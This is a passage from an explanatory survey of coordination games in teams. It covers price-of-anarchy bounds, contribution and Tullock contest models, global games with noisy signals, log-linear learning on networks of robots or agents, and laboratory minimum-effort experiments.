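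This doesn't contradict the guarantee of half the best value, which requires each agent to earn its marginal contribution. Here every agent is essential, so each one's marginal contribution is 4, and these total 16, more than the project is worth. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović show that when returns increase with effort, equal sharing and the Shapley value do as well as any rule that gives out no more than a project's value, since their strong price of anarchy is at most k. They conclude that when agents' efforts are complementary, the way to keep losses low is to keep projects small.

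### Projects for two

Agents may find it easier to agree in pairs than in large groups. *Contribution Games in Networks* (Anshelevich and Hoefer, 2010) studies people who each divide a budget of effort among projects shared with neighbours in a network. Each project gives both partners the same reward. Someone who shifts effort therefore changes their partners' combined payoffs by as much as their own, so any move that benefits one person raises the total. This makes the assignment with the highest total payoff stable, so the price of stability is 1.

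The price of anarchy, however, has no limit. For example, four people in a row each have one unit of effort, and each pair of neighbours shares a project. The middle project pays each partner 100 if both put in all their effort, and the two end projects pay each partner 1. If the middle two are working with their outer neighbours, neither gains by switching to the middle project alone, so the group can stay stuck at a total of 4 when it could have had 200.

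Anshelevich and Hoefer therefore look for *pairwise equilibria*, in which no single person or pair can do better by moving. In several kinds of game, they find that the worst pairwise equilibrium is worth at least half the best total, although such an equilibrium does not always exist.

| How a project's reward depends on effort | When a pairwise equilibrium is certain to exist | Price of anarchy for pairs |
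|---|---|---|
| Each partner's extra effort adds more and more | If the project pays nothing unless both contribute | 2 |
| Extra effort adds less and less | Not guaranteed | 2 |
| Only the smaller effort counts, with growing returns | If everyone has the same budget | 2, with equal budgets |
| Only the smaller effort counts, with diminishing returns | Always | 2 |
| Only the larger effort counts | Always | 2 |
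| Proportional to the sum of the two efforts | Not guaranteed | 1 |

The reasoning is simplest for growing returns, where there is a best assignment in which each person puts all their effort into a single project. For each project in that assignment, at least one of the two partners must already earn as much as the project would pay them, or the pair would have moved to it together. These partners are all different people, so their current payoffs add up to at least the sum of the rewards, each counted once. The best assignment pays each reward twice, once to each partner, so it is worth at most twice the current total. If projects have up to k partners who can all move together, the same argument gives a factor of k.

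The row of four can reach this limit. If the middle project gives each partner 1.01 instead of 100, the middle two will leave their outer neighbours, who then get nothing, and the total drops from 4 to 2.02. If people could move only one at a time, the better arrangement would be stable. So letting pairs move together, which rules out the worst stable assignments, can also rule out the best one.

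Sometimes it rules out all of them. In another of Anshelevich and Hoefer's examples, Eve, Finn and Gia each have one unit of effort. Finn's projects with Eve and with Gia pay both partners 3 for every unit that either puts in, while Eve and Gia's joint project pays each of them 2 per unit. Acting alone, Eve and Gia each choose their project with Finn and earn 3 from their own effort. If they both moved to their joint project, each would earn 4 from their combined effort. But either could then go back to Finn and earn 3 from her own effort plus 2 from the other's. Eve and Gia face a prisoner's dilemma, so there is no pairwise equilibrium.

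Bachrach and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for teams that never settle into a stable arrangement. In their model, groups form at random, small ones more often than large ones, and each group switches to the choices that maximise its combined payoff. If every agent earns at least its marginal contribution, the long-run average total value is at least 24% of the best possible with four agents. With 100 agents, the guarantee falls to just under 10%.

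### Contestants who choose their own contests

Crowdsourcing platforms such as Topcoder post their clients' problems as contests and let contestants decide which ones to enter. *The Price of Anarchy of Self-Selection in Tullock Contests* (Chan, Parkes and Lakhani, 2020) models how much a platform loses by leaving this choice to them. Each contestant picks one of several similar contests and then decides how much effort to make. In a Tullock contest, a contestant's chance of winning is their own effort divided by the total effort in that contest. Their payoff is that chance times the value of winning, minus their effort. Chan and colleagues assume that the platform wants as much total effort as possible, since losing submissions can also be useful.

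Suppose winning is worth 1 to everyone. In a contest with k identical contestants, total effort is (k − 1)/k and each contestant's expected payoff is 1/k². With four contestants and two contests, putting two in each gives a total effort of 1. Putting three in one and one in the other gives 0.67, because a lone contestant wins without trying. The even split is also the stable one, since a contestant in a group of three would raise their payoff from 1/9 to 1/4 by moving. A newcomer to a busier contest expects a lower payoff and adds less to total effort, so self-interest spreads contestants out as the platform would want.

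Chan and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 if the contestants are identical and there are at least twice as many of them as contests. With only three contestants and two contests, the stable assignment puts two in one contest and one in the other, and total effort is 0.5. The platform would get 0.67 if all three entered the same contest.

If contestants value winning differently, the price of anarchy is at most twice the number of contests multiplied by the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. With two contests and a tenfold difference in values, the bound is 40. Chan and colleagues simulated contests, drawing each contestant's value at random between 0 and 1 and averaging over 100 cases. With ten contestants, the average price of anarchy was 1.05 for two contests and 1.10 for three. With 15 contestants, it was 1.04 for two contests and 1.07 for three. The bounds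 they derived for these cases ranged from about 50 to 139, because a single contestant who places very little value on winning makes the bound very large.

These cases were small because Chan and colleagues found the best assignment by checking every possibility. For up to 960 contestants, they used an approximation, and the results suggested that the ratio approaches 1 as the number of contestants grows. *Self-Allocation in Contests* (2017) also finds that letting contestants choose for themselves maximises total effort when there are many contestants, or in certain types of contest with any number.

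### What the ratios leave out

The price of anarchy doesn't depend on how likely the worst stable assignment is. In the four-agent example, it is 7 whether the agents nearly always end up on A or almost never do. Predicting how often they end up there requires a theory of how they form beliefs and adjust their choices.

The ratios also do not show who bears the loss. When the team moves from its best assignment to all four agents on B, three agents drop from 4 to 3 and the fourth rises from 2 to 3. The total is lower, but everyone earns the same, which some managers might prefer. In the row of four people, the whole loss falls on the outer two, who get nothing, while the middle two gain slightly.

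Total value also leaves out effort, which can change both the size of the loss and which assignments are stable. Suppose the effort of working on B lowers an agent's payoff by 2, while working on A takes no effort. With three agents on B and one on A, all four earn a net payoff of 2. The agent on A would get only 1 by joining B, and an agent on B would get only 1 by moving to A, so the best assignment is stable. All four on A is stable too, with a total of 2. The price of anarchy is still 7 when based only on the value of completed tasks, but it is 4 when effort is subtracted, because the best net total is 14 − 6 = 8.

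In the contests, the platform wants effort and the contestants would rather avoid it. With three contestants and two contests, the platform gets a quarter less effort than the maximum possible when the contestants choose for themselves. But their combined payoff in that stable assignment is 1.5, compared with 0.33 if the platform put all three in one contest.

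## Predicting which stable assignment the agents will reach

The four agents could stay on A or stay on B, because both assignments are stable, and the payoff table alone doesn't determine which one they will reach. Economists have predicted this in two main ways. Some give each agent slightly different information about the payoffs and work out what a rational agent would then choose. Others let the agents revise their choices repeatedly, with occasional mistakes, and work out which assignment the team spends most of its time in.

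### Adding a little noise

In a *global game*, each agent observes the payoffs of a coordination game with slight private noise. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains it with one of their examples. Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests, and θ − 1 if not.

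If both players know θ exactly, each should invest when θ is above 1 and stay out when θ is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are stable outcomes.

Now suppose that neither player sees θ exactly. Each gets a private signal, which is θ plus a random error, and before the signals arrive every value of θ is equally likely. A player who sees 0.4 thinks that θ is probably near 0.4. The other player's signal is probably near 0.4 as well, but it could be a little higher or a little lower, and the other player has the same doubts. With normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reasoning goes like this:

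1. A player whose signal is below 0 expects to lose money even if the other one invests, and so stays out.
2. A player whose signal is just above 0 knows that the other's signal could easily be below 0, in which case the other will stay out. Investing doesn't pay unless the signal is above about 0.15, even if the other player invests at every signal above 0.
3. Both players can work this out, so neither invests at a signal below 0.15. The same argument then rules out investing below 0.25, then below 0.31, then below 0.36, and so on.
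4. The argument also runs downwards from the top. Both players invest at signals above 1, so it pays to invest above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on.

The two sequences meet at 0.5, so the only strategy left is to invest when the signal is above 0.5 and stay out when it is below. Smaller errors make each step shorter, but the sequences still meet there.

A tiny amount of noise leaves only one of the two possible outcomes, and it isn't always the better one. If θ is 0.4 and the noise is very small, both players almost certainly stay out and get nothing, although they would each earn 0.4 by investing together.

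### The uniform-belief test

A player whose signal is 0.5 thinks the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out. Investing then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, the same as staying out, so the cut-off is 0.5.

The same reasoning works for larger teams. An agent whose signal is exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether its own error was high or low, so its signal is equally likely to have any rank in the team. The number of other agents with signals above the cut-off is therefore equally likely to be any number from zero to all of them. Oyama (2023) proves the equivalent result for a very large population in *Global Games I*, whatever the distribution of the errors.

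When the noise is slight, nearly all the signals fall on the same side of the cut-off. An economist can then predict that the whole team will choose the task that an agent would choose if they thought every number of other participants was equally likely. Morris and Shin call such beliefs "Laplacian", after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed treating unknown events as equally likely. They don't think that real people go through the long chain of reasoning about each other's signals. The Laplacian shortcut lets an economist find the outcome without following that chain.

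In the stag hunt, even beliefs favour the hare, so the test predicts that both hunters will chase hares.

One of Oyama's examples is close to a threshold task. Joining costs an agent c, and everyone who joins receives 1 if enough agents take part. Suppose the task needs 60% of a large population. An agent with a uniform belief about the share that will join thinks there is a 40% chance of reaching 60%, so it joins if c is below 0.4. At a cost of 0.3 everyone joins, but at 0.5 nobody does, although each agent would gain 0.5 if they all joined. Tasks that need a larger share of the population are therefore harder to start, even for the same reward.

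For the four agents choosing between A and B, the test averages over the number of other agents on B.

| Other agents on B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from choosing B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Payoff from choosing A | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 1.04 |

The agents choose B and produce a total value of 12. If B were worth 6 instead of 12, the average payoff would be 0.88 from B and still 1.04 from A, so all four would go to A and produce 2, although three agents on B and one on A would be stable and produce 8. The prediction changes from A to B when the value of B rises above about 7.14.

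These averages are closely related to the potential function. The four payoffs from B in the table add up to 7, the potential when everyone is on B, and the four from A add up to 4.17, the potential when everyone is on A. So the test picks whichever of these two assignments has the higher potential. Oyama makes the same connection for large populations. If joining becomes more attractive as others join, the potential is always highest when everyone joins or when nobody does.

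### When the prediction is reliable

The standard theorem needs four assumptions, which Oyama lists:

- Joining never becomes less attractive as more of the others join.
- Joining never becomes less attractive as conditions improve.
- There are some conditions so good that joining always pays, and some so bad that it never does.
- There is exactly one level of conditions at which an agent with a uniform belief is indifferent.

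The first assumption fails in the four-agent example. The gain from choosing B instead of A is −0.5 if no other agent is on B, −0.67 if one is, 3 if two are, and 1 if all three are. It drops from 3 to 1 because the fourth agent on B dilutes the reward and gives up having task A to itself.

However, the gain changes sign only once, from negative to positive, and a weaker version of the theorem in Morris and Shin's survey covers payoffs of this kind. It also requires that a higher signal is always stronger evidence of a higher state, which is true of normally distributed errors. Under these conditions there is exactly one equilibrium in which every agent uses a cut-off. Unlike the standard theorem, this version does not rule out equilibria in which agents follow other kinds of rules.

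To turn the example into a global game, suppose that working on B has a cost, which each agent sees with a small error. The cost can be negative if the agents enjoy the work. An agent whose enjoyment is worth more than 0.67 will choose B whatever the others do, and an agent whose cost is above 3 will never choose it. The cut-off cost is the difference between the two averages, 1.75 − 1.04 = 0.71. Near this cut-off, the gain from choosing B still changes sign only once, so the cut-off rule is an equilibrium when the errors are small. The actual cost is zero, well below 0.71, so all four agents choose B.

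The prediction is much less certain when B is worth 6. The gain from choosing B is then −0.5, −0.67, 1 and −0.5 when zero, one, two and three others are on B, so it is positive only with exactly two others. Because the gain changes sign twice, neither version of the theorem applies, and the prediction that everyone goes to A is a rule of thumb.

Another reason for caution is that identical agents who use the same cut-off and see almost the same signal nearly always make the same choice. To split three on B and one on A, they would need *symmetry breaking*, which means any device that lets identical agents make different choices.

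The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. In *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, Vasconcelos and Touri (2025) study agents whose signals are random counts. This is a good approximation for bacteria, which sense signalling molecules before acting together. Vasconcelos and Touri prove that an equilibrium with cut-off rules exists when payoffs are linear in the agents' actions. The exact cut-off is very hard to calculate for a finite number of agents, but the potential function makes the problem manageable when there are infinitely many. In their numerical examples, this function has a single peak.

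Public information is a more serious problem for the theory. Morris and Shin point out that financial markets can react strongly to a central banker's announcement even if it only repeats what everyone already knew, because each trader learns that all the others have heard it. In the same way, agents who all see the same precise signal no longer have to guess what the others saw, so the theory can no longer rely on their doubts about each other.

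Whether there is a single equilibrium therefore depends on how precise the private signals are compared with the public ones. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the criticisms of the theory. Market prices, for example, are public signals that the agents themselves produce, and they can bring back several equilibria. A shared screen that shows a team how many agents are on each task may have the same effect, so the team's manager should not count on private noise to select the outcome.

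### Robots choosing between two tasks

The examples so far have one uncertain quantity. Wei and Vasconcelos study a case with two, in which each robot chooses between two tasks without knowing how difficult either one is.

There are N robots in a network, and each one has K neighbours. The difficulty of each task is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, independently of the other task. Each robot receives one signal for each task, equal to the true difficulty plus its own normally distributed error. A robot that picks task t receives

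(fraction of its neighbours on task t) − K × θₜ / N,

where θₜ is the difficulty of the task.

If the robots know the difficulties and all choose task 1, each gets 1 − K × θ₁/N. A robot that moved to task 2 alone would get −K × θ₂/N, so it stays as long as θ₁ − θ₂ is at most N/K. By the same calculation for task 2, having all the robots on task 1 and having them all on task 2 are both stable whenever the difficulties differ by no more than N/K. With ten robots that have four neighbours each, that limit is 2.5.

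With noisy signals, a robot must estimate both the difficulties and what its neighbours will do. It prefers task 1 if the share of neighbours it expects to find there is at least

1/2 + (K / 2N) × (expected difficulty of task 1 − expected difficulty of task 2).

If the tasks seem equally difficult, the robot should go where it expects most of its neighbours to be. If task 1 seems harder, the robot should choose it only if it expects more than a bare majority of them there.

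Wei and Vasconcelos prove that "take the task that looks easier" is an equilibrium when the robots know almost nothing about the difficulties before their signals arrive (a very diffuse prior). A robot's best estimate of each difficulty is then the signal itself. If its two signals are equal and all its neighbours follow the rule, it thinks each neighbour is equally likely to see either task as easier, so it has no reason to prefer one task.

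When task 1 looks easier to a robot, it probably is easier, and the robot's neighbours have probably noticed this too. Both are reasons to choose task 1. For example, suppose there are ten robots with four neighbours each, the errors in their signals have variance 1, and one robot's signals make task 1 look easier by 1. Task 1 is the better choice for that robot if at least 30% of its neighbours choose it, and the robot expects 69% to do so. Choosing the task that looks easier is therefore the best response to neighbours who do the same.

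The theorem shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. But if all robots compare the gap between their signals with the same cut-off, only a cut-off of zero gives an equilibrium. A robot whose gap equals the cut-off always expects half of its neighbours to fall on each side, so it is indifferent only if the tasks look equally hard.

When the robots have useful prior knowledge, the rule changes and they should discount their signals, because an extreme signal is partly error. If the difficulties of the two tasks have variances of 2 and 1 and the errors have variance 1, a robot should multiply its first signal by 2/3 and its second by 1/2. If both signals are 3, its estimates are 2 and 1.5, so task 2 seems easier.

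The robot also has to allow for how its neighbours discount their own signals. Even if they all follow a rule whose boundary is a straight line on a graph of the two signals, the boundary of the robot's best response may be a curve. Wei and Vasconcelos approximate the curve with a straight line, giving more weight to the signals that occur most often. They then calculate the best response to that line and repeat until the line stops changing.

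They ran this procedure for ten robots with the variances in the example. When each robot was linked to at least 40% of the team, the cut-off was almost exactly zero, so the robots chose according to their signals. In sparser networks the cut-off moved away from zero, to about 3.5 at a density of 30%, 9 at 20% and 20 at 10%. Signals in this example rarely go beyond 5 in either direction, so in the sparsest network practically every robot takes task 1 whatever its signal.

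Difficulty is multiplied by K/N, so in a sparse network it hardly matters compared with matching one's neighbours. A shared habit of taking either task is then self-sustaining. The prior works like public information, since every robot knows it and knows that the others know it. When the prior is informative enough, more than one outcome is again possible.

### Measuring how well agents coordinate

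Noise also means that some agents will make the wrong choice. Vasconcelos and Touri (2023), in *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams*, propose a way to measure how often this happens. In their model, each of N agents decides whether to join a single task of difficulty x. An agent that joins gets

λ × (number of others who join) / N − x,

where λ is the strength of the benefit from company, and an agent that stays out gets 0.

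With a very diffuse prior, the equilibrium cut-off for N agents is (λ/2) × (1 − 1/N). The uniform-belief test gives the same cut-off. For example, with four agents and λ = 1, an agent that thinks zero, one, two or three others are equally likely to join expects 1.5 to join, so the cut-off is 1.5/4 = 0.375. With the same λ, the cut-off is 0.45 for ten agents and approaches 0.5 as the team grows.

*Coordination efficiency* is the probability, averaged over the agents, that an agent makes the same choice as an observer who knows the true difficulty and uses this cut-off. Agents can score highly and still earn less than they could. If all four joined, each would get 0.75 − x, so they would all benefit at any difficulty x below 0.75. At a difficulty of 0.6, the observer stays out, so agents who also stay out get a perfect score, but each misses the 0.15 they would get if all four joined.

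Vasconcelos and Touri compare two ways of choosing when the prior is informative. In equilibrium play, each agent uses the cut-off that is best given that everyone else uses it too. Under the simpler "certainty equivalent" rule, each agent estimates the difficulty from its signal and acts as if the estimate were exact. In their numerical results, which assume infinitely many agents, agents earn more in equilibrium play, but the simpler rule has higher coordination efficiency.

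When λ = 1 and the difficulty and the errors both have variance 1, the simpler rule is to join at any signal below 1. In equilibrium, agents join at signals up to about 1.44. An agent with a signal of 1.44 knows that the difficulty is usually closer to zero than its signal and that most others have probably seen lower signals, so it expects about 72% of them to join. The average payoff is about 0.92 in equilibrium and 0.85 under the simpler rule. The share of agents who match the observer is about 78% in equilibrium and 79% under the simpler rule.

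This follows from the definition of the measure, although Vasconcelos and Touri describe it as counter-intuitive. The measure scores correct guesses about whether the difficulty is above or below the observer's cut-off, and no rule can score higher than comparing the best estimate with that cut-off. Equilibrium agents join more often than the observer would, which lowers their score but raises everyone's payoff, because each extra participant makes the task more rewarding for the others. A manager who cares about output should therefore prefer the equilibrium rule here, although it looks less coordinated.

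The paper also derives an upper limit on coordination efficiency that depends only on how noisy the signals are. If a designer needs robots to agree more often than this limit allows, the robots need less noisy signals, because better decision rules won't help.

### Learning by trial and error

In global games, agents reason carefully and choose once. In practice, they can often watch what the others do and switch tasks. If they switch only when they gain from it, a team that starts on A stays there. The prediction changes if agents sometimes make mistakes.

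*Log-linear learning*, which the economist Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, is the standard model. At each step, one agent chosen at random reconsiders its task while the others stay put. It picks each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × the payoff from that option).

The number β measures how rational the agent is. When β is 0, the agent picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the better option more reliably. With moderate β, it usually chooses well and is less likely to make large mistakes than small ones.

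Over a long time, the team visits each assignment with a certain frequency, which we can work out from the potential function. Take two assignments, X and Y, that differ only in the choice of one agent. The team moves from X to Y when that agent gets its turn and picks its task in Y, and it moves back when the agent gets its turn and picks its task in X. The agent's chance of getting a turn is the same in both cases. So the ratio of the two probabilities is

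exp(β × (payoff in Y − payoff in X)).

The potential changes by the same amount as the payoff of an agent who switches, so this equals exp(β × (potential of Y − potential of X)). Now suppose the team spends time in each assignment in proportion to

exp(β × potential).

Then, for every such pair, moves from X to Y and from Y to X happen equally often, so the frequencies stay the same. Since the agents can get from any assignment to any other, this is the only long-run distribution. As β grows, the team spends nearly all its time in the assignment with the highest potential.

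In the four-agent example, the potential is 7 with everyone on B and 4.17 with everyone on A, so log-linear learning favours B. This agrees with the uniform-belief test, but the distribution contains more information than the test.

| β | All on A | One or two on B | Three on B | All on B | Average total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 63% | 25% | 6% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 2% | 9% | 53% | 36% | 11.9 |
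| 2 | under 1% | under 1% | 35% | 64% | 12.6 |
| 5 | under 1% | under 1% | 3% | 97% | 12.1 |

The team does best when its agents are moderately rational. The best assignment for the team, with three agents on B and one on A, is unstable, but agents who make some mistakes keep returning to it. This is partly because there are four ways to choose which agent works on A and only one way to put everyone on B. The mistakes are a crude form of symmetry breaking. Fully rational agents all end up on B and produce 12.

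The two theories can also make different predictions. If B is worth 7, the uniform-belief test predicts that everyone chooses A, for a total of 2. But the assignment with the highest potential is three agents on B and one on A, so agents who follow log-linear learning with a high β spend most of their time there and produce 9. The predictions differ in this way whenever B is worth between 6.5 and 8. The test compares only everyone choosing A with everyone choosing B, because agents who use the same cut-off can't split up. Learning agents revise their choices in turn, so they can fill a gap left by others.

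If B is worth 6, potential is highest when all agents are on A, as the test predicts. Even then, having three agents on B is more common than having all on A until β reaches about 8.

The team may also take a very long time to reach its long-run behavior. To get from A to B, it has to pass through assignments where one or two agents are on B earning nothing. If everyone starts on A and B is worth 12, getting three agents onto B takes about 320 steps on average when β is 5 and about 80,000 when β is 10. More rational agents are more likely to be on B eventually, but they also take much longer to leave A. A manager who can observe only the first few hundred decisions should pay more attention to where the team starts than to which assignment has the higher potential.

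### How networks affect learning

Agents in large teams usually respond only to those they work with. In a series of papers, Marcos Vasconcelos and colleagues study whether more connections can make up for limited rationality. Agents in a network decide whether to join a task, and they revise their choices by log-linear learning. Success is the share of time the whole team spends in the assignment with the highest potential.

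Which stable assignment the agents reach depends on how payoffs grow with the number of neighbours. In *Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023), every agent has K neighbours. An agent that joins gets the fraction of its neighbours who also join, minus K × θ/N. The robots get the same payoff from a task, but these agents can also stay out and get 0. Higher rationality always makes the team more likely to be in the assignment with the highest potential. Extra neighbours are certain to make this more likely only if K is above N/(2θ).

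That condition is restrictive because extra neighbours add to the cost of the task but not to its maximum benefit. When each agent has more than N/(2θ) neighbours, the assignment with the highest potential is the one where nobody joins. Zhang and Vasconcelos therefore prove that better-connected teams avoid a difficult task more reliably. With 20 agents and a difficulty of 5.1, nobody joining has the highest potential in any network with at least two neighbours per agent. With a difficulty of 3, this requires at least four neighbours per agent.

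Below the limit, their simulations suggest that extra neighbours make coordination less likely. This is probably because the two outcomes become more evenly matched as K approaches N/(2θ), so agents must be more rational to tell them apart. With 20 agents and a difficulty of 3, the outcomes are much more evenly matched with three neighbours than with two.

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) obtains a more general result by changing the payoffs. An agent that joins now gets 1 for each neighbour who joins and loses θ for each neighbour it has. The assignment with the highest potential has everyone joining if θ is below 1/2 and nobody joining if θ is above 1/2. For any level of rationality above zero, adding a link between two agents makes this assignment more likely, whether or not the agents have equal numbers of neighbours.

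Extra neighbours help here because doubling an agent's neighbours roughly doubles the difference in payoff between a good and a bad choice. Since β multiplies payoffs, this has much the same effect as doubling β. Wang and colleagues give a level of rationality that is always enough to reach a chosen probability of coordination, and this level is proportional to 1/K. For 14 agents, a difficulty of 0.3 and a 90% chance that everyone has joined, it is about 12 with two neighbours each, 6 with four, and 1.9 if all the agents are linked. These are upper limits, so the agents may need less rationality.

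Agents can coordinate reliably on the worse outcome. If everyone joins, each agent gets K × (1 − θ), which is positive whenever θ is below 1. When θ is between 1/2 and 1, all the agents would be better off if everyone joined, but the assignment with the highest potential is for nobody to join. In that range, adding links makes this coordination failure more certain.

If the number of links is fixed, it seems best to spread them evenly. Wang and colleagues prove this when β is small. For very large networks, they reach the same conclusion through an approximation, provided that no agent has a disproportionate number of links. In other cases, they prove only that an even network has the best guaranteed minimum, and it is not known whether an even network is always best. In their simulations with 14 agents and 42 links, the network that gave every agent six neighbours did better than the uneven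 networks they generated at random.

Unless the difficulty is exactly 1/2, a team spends less time in the assignment with the highest potential when its network is uneven than when it is even. The reduction grows with the number of agents, the variance in how many neighbours they have, and the square of β. With 14 agents, a difficulty of 0.3, a β of 1 and a variance of 2, the formula implies that the team would spend about 13% less time in that assignment.

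Links may also take up meeting time, radio traffic or attention. In *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization*, Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos (2025) model a designer who sets the strength of each link between 0 and 1 and is penalized for the total. When any two agents may be linked, some optimal design gives every pair a link of the same strength. If the agents are rational enough, the best strength falls as they become more rational. The proof of this last result covers tasks hard enough that staying out has the highest potential.

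If some links are impossible, equal strengths are no longer always best. For five agents in a line, the optimal design makes the two outer links slightly stronger than the two inner ones, at 0.54 and 0.51. For a star, in which one agent is linked to the other four, all the links should have the same strength. In the numerical comparisons, the star does slightly worse than the line, although both have four links. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the star depends so much on its central agent, who is as prone to mistakes as the others.

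## What people do in experiments

Economists can test these predictions in a laboratory, where they set the payoffs and pay participants real money according to what the group does. Most participants are students. They usually play the same game for several rounds without talking to each other, and they learn the result after each round.

### When the lowest effort counts

The best-known experiments on complementarity use the *minimum-effort game*, which van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran with students in Texas. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort, and earns

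$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number).

This is a stag hunt with seven levels. If everyone picks 7, each player earns $1.30 a round, and if everyone picks 1, each earns $0.70. Any number is stable if the whole group picks it, because going higher costs a player money for no gain, and going lower loses 20 cents for every 10 saved. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only $0.10.

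*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes how much effort players chose in groups of 14 to 16. Their first choices varied widely, but choices then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the players were choosing 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never hurt, and by the fifth round 96% were choosing 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% returned to 1 within five rounds. The players seem to have understood their incentives well, but did not trust 13 or more other people to choose 7.

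When the same two people played together throughout, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. With the same payoffs but a new partner every round, players' choices drifted without a clear trend.

The potential function explains most of this. For this game it is 0.20 times the lowest number minus 0.10 times the sum of everyone's numbers. If n players all pick the number e, it equals 0.10 × e × (2 − n). With three or more players it is highest when everyone picks 1, so log-linear learning predicts the collapse. With two players it is zero whenever both pick the same number, so the theory doesn't predict any particular number, which fits the drifting choices of the changing pairs. Fixed pairs did better than the theory predicts. A player with a permanent partner can keep picking 7 for a few rounds to show the other that it is safe, and recover the lost earnings later.

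Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects the results of several studies that used variants of the game. The table shows the lowest number in each group in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
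| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Adding even a third player makes a big difference. Suppose a player in the Texas game expects either that everyone else will pick 7 or that at least one person will pick 1. Picking 7 is then better than picking 1 only if the chance that everyone else picks 7 is above 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50% sure of that person, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be about 95% sure of each of them.

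Large groups sometimes avoid collapse. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran a game in which nine players earned more when the group's median number was higher and when their own number was close to it. Crawford reports that almost every group settled at its first-round median. One cautious player can drag down a minimum but has little effect on a median. A group's first attempt therefore matters much more in tasks that can do without a few people than in tasks that need everyone.

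### Recovering from a collapse

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied whether money can rescue a group that has already failed. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played the employees of four-person firms for 30 rounds. Each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the firm),

where B is a bonus rate. For the first ten rounds B was 6, which makes effort very risky. Someone who raises their effort from 0 to 10 hours gains 10 if the other three do the same and loses 50 if they don't. Effort is worthwhile only for someone who is about 94% sure of each colleague. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 firms had a lowest effort of zero.

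Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum effort ten rounds later. Among the 38 that had been stuck at zero, 15 had all four employees working 40 hours by round 20, and 11 were still at zero. Restarting the game without changing the bonus did not raise minimum effort.

This contradicts the theory in two ways. With four employees and a cost of 5 per hour, the potential is highest at zero hours unless the bonus is above 20, so even a bonus of 14 should not have worked. A larger rise in the bonus should also work better than a smaller one, but among firms that had been stuck at zero, 8 of 14 recovered fully with a bonus of 8 or 10, compared with 7 of 24 with a bonus of 14.

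Brandts and Cooper argue that the rise mattered mainly as a signal. All four employees saw it at the same time, so each could expect the others to try again. Every stuck firm had at least one employee who immediately raised their effort by 20 hours or more, and firms with more such employees tended to end up with a higher minimum effort.

The recovery often lasted after the bonus was cut. Brandts and Cooper reduced the bonus from 14 to 10 or 6 in 19 firms, and 10 of those firms had the same minimum effort nine rounds after the cut as just before it. After a cut to 6, the average minimum fell sharply but stayed above its level in the first ten rounds. At the same bonus rate, firms that had once succeeded did better than firms that had not. A manager may therefore be able to get a team out of a coordination failure with a temporary payment.

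Starting small can also prevent the collapse. Weber began with pairs, who usually reached 7, and slowly added players until there were 12. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest number from every earlier round, and everyone knew this. Three of these groups were still at 7 when they reached full size, and two others kept a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds. All five groups that started with 12 players fell to 1. So did all three groups that added people who did not know the group's history, and they had collapsed by the time they had eight members.

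The difference between growing and starting large is only weakly significant if each group counts as one observation, because there were so few groups. In a related experiment, Weber let participants act as managers and decide how fast their groups grew. All four managers added people too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that coordinated on 6 and 7.

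In the weakest-link experiment reported in *One Step at a Time* (2020), the groups that coordinated best at high stakes were those whose stakes had risen in small steps. The other groups either faced high stakes from the beginning or jumped from low to high stakes after a few rounds.

Players can also protect a group from low effort by choosing its members. Arno Riedl and co-authors let people in a minimum-effort game decide whom to interact with, and groups reached the fully efficient outcome whatever their size. High-effort players excluded low-effort ones, who then learned to work harder. Total earnings were 40% to 60% higher than in games without this choice.

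Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that a group may keep failing to coordinate because its members are unusually averse to risk, rather than because it failed early on. This could explain why some groups in the same experiment settle high and others low. It is a less convincing explanation for the bonus experiment, where the same people changed their behaviour after a change in pay.

### How well global games predict behaviour

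The theory of global games predicts a group's choice from the payoffs alone. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested how closely this prediction matches what people do. For three coordination games and a lottery, they measured the sure payment that each participant considered as good as playing. A low figure for a coordination game means that the participant does not trust the others to join or dislikes risk in general. Comparing it with the figure for the lottery helps to separate these explanations.

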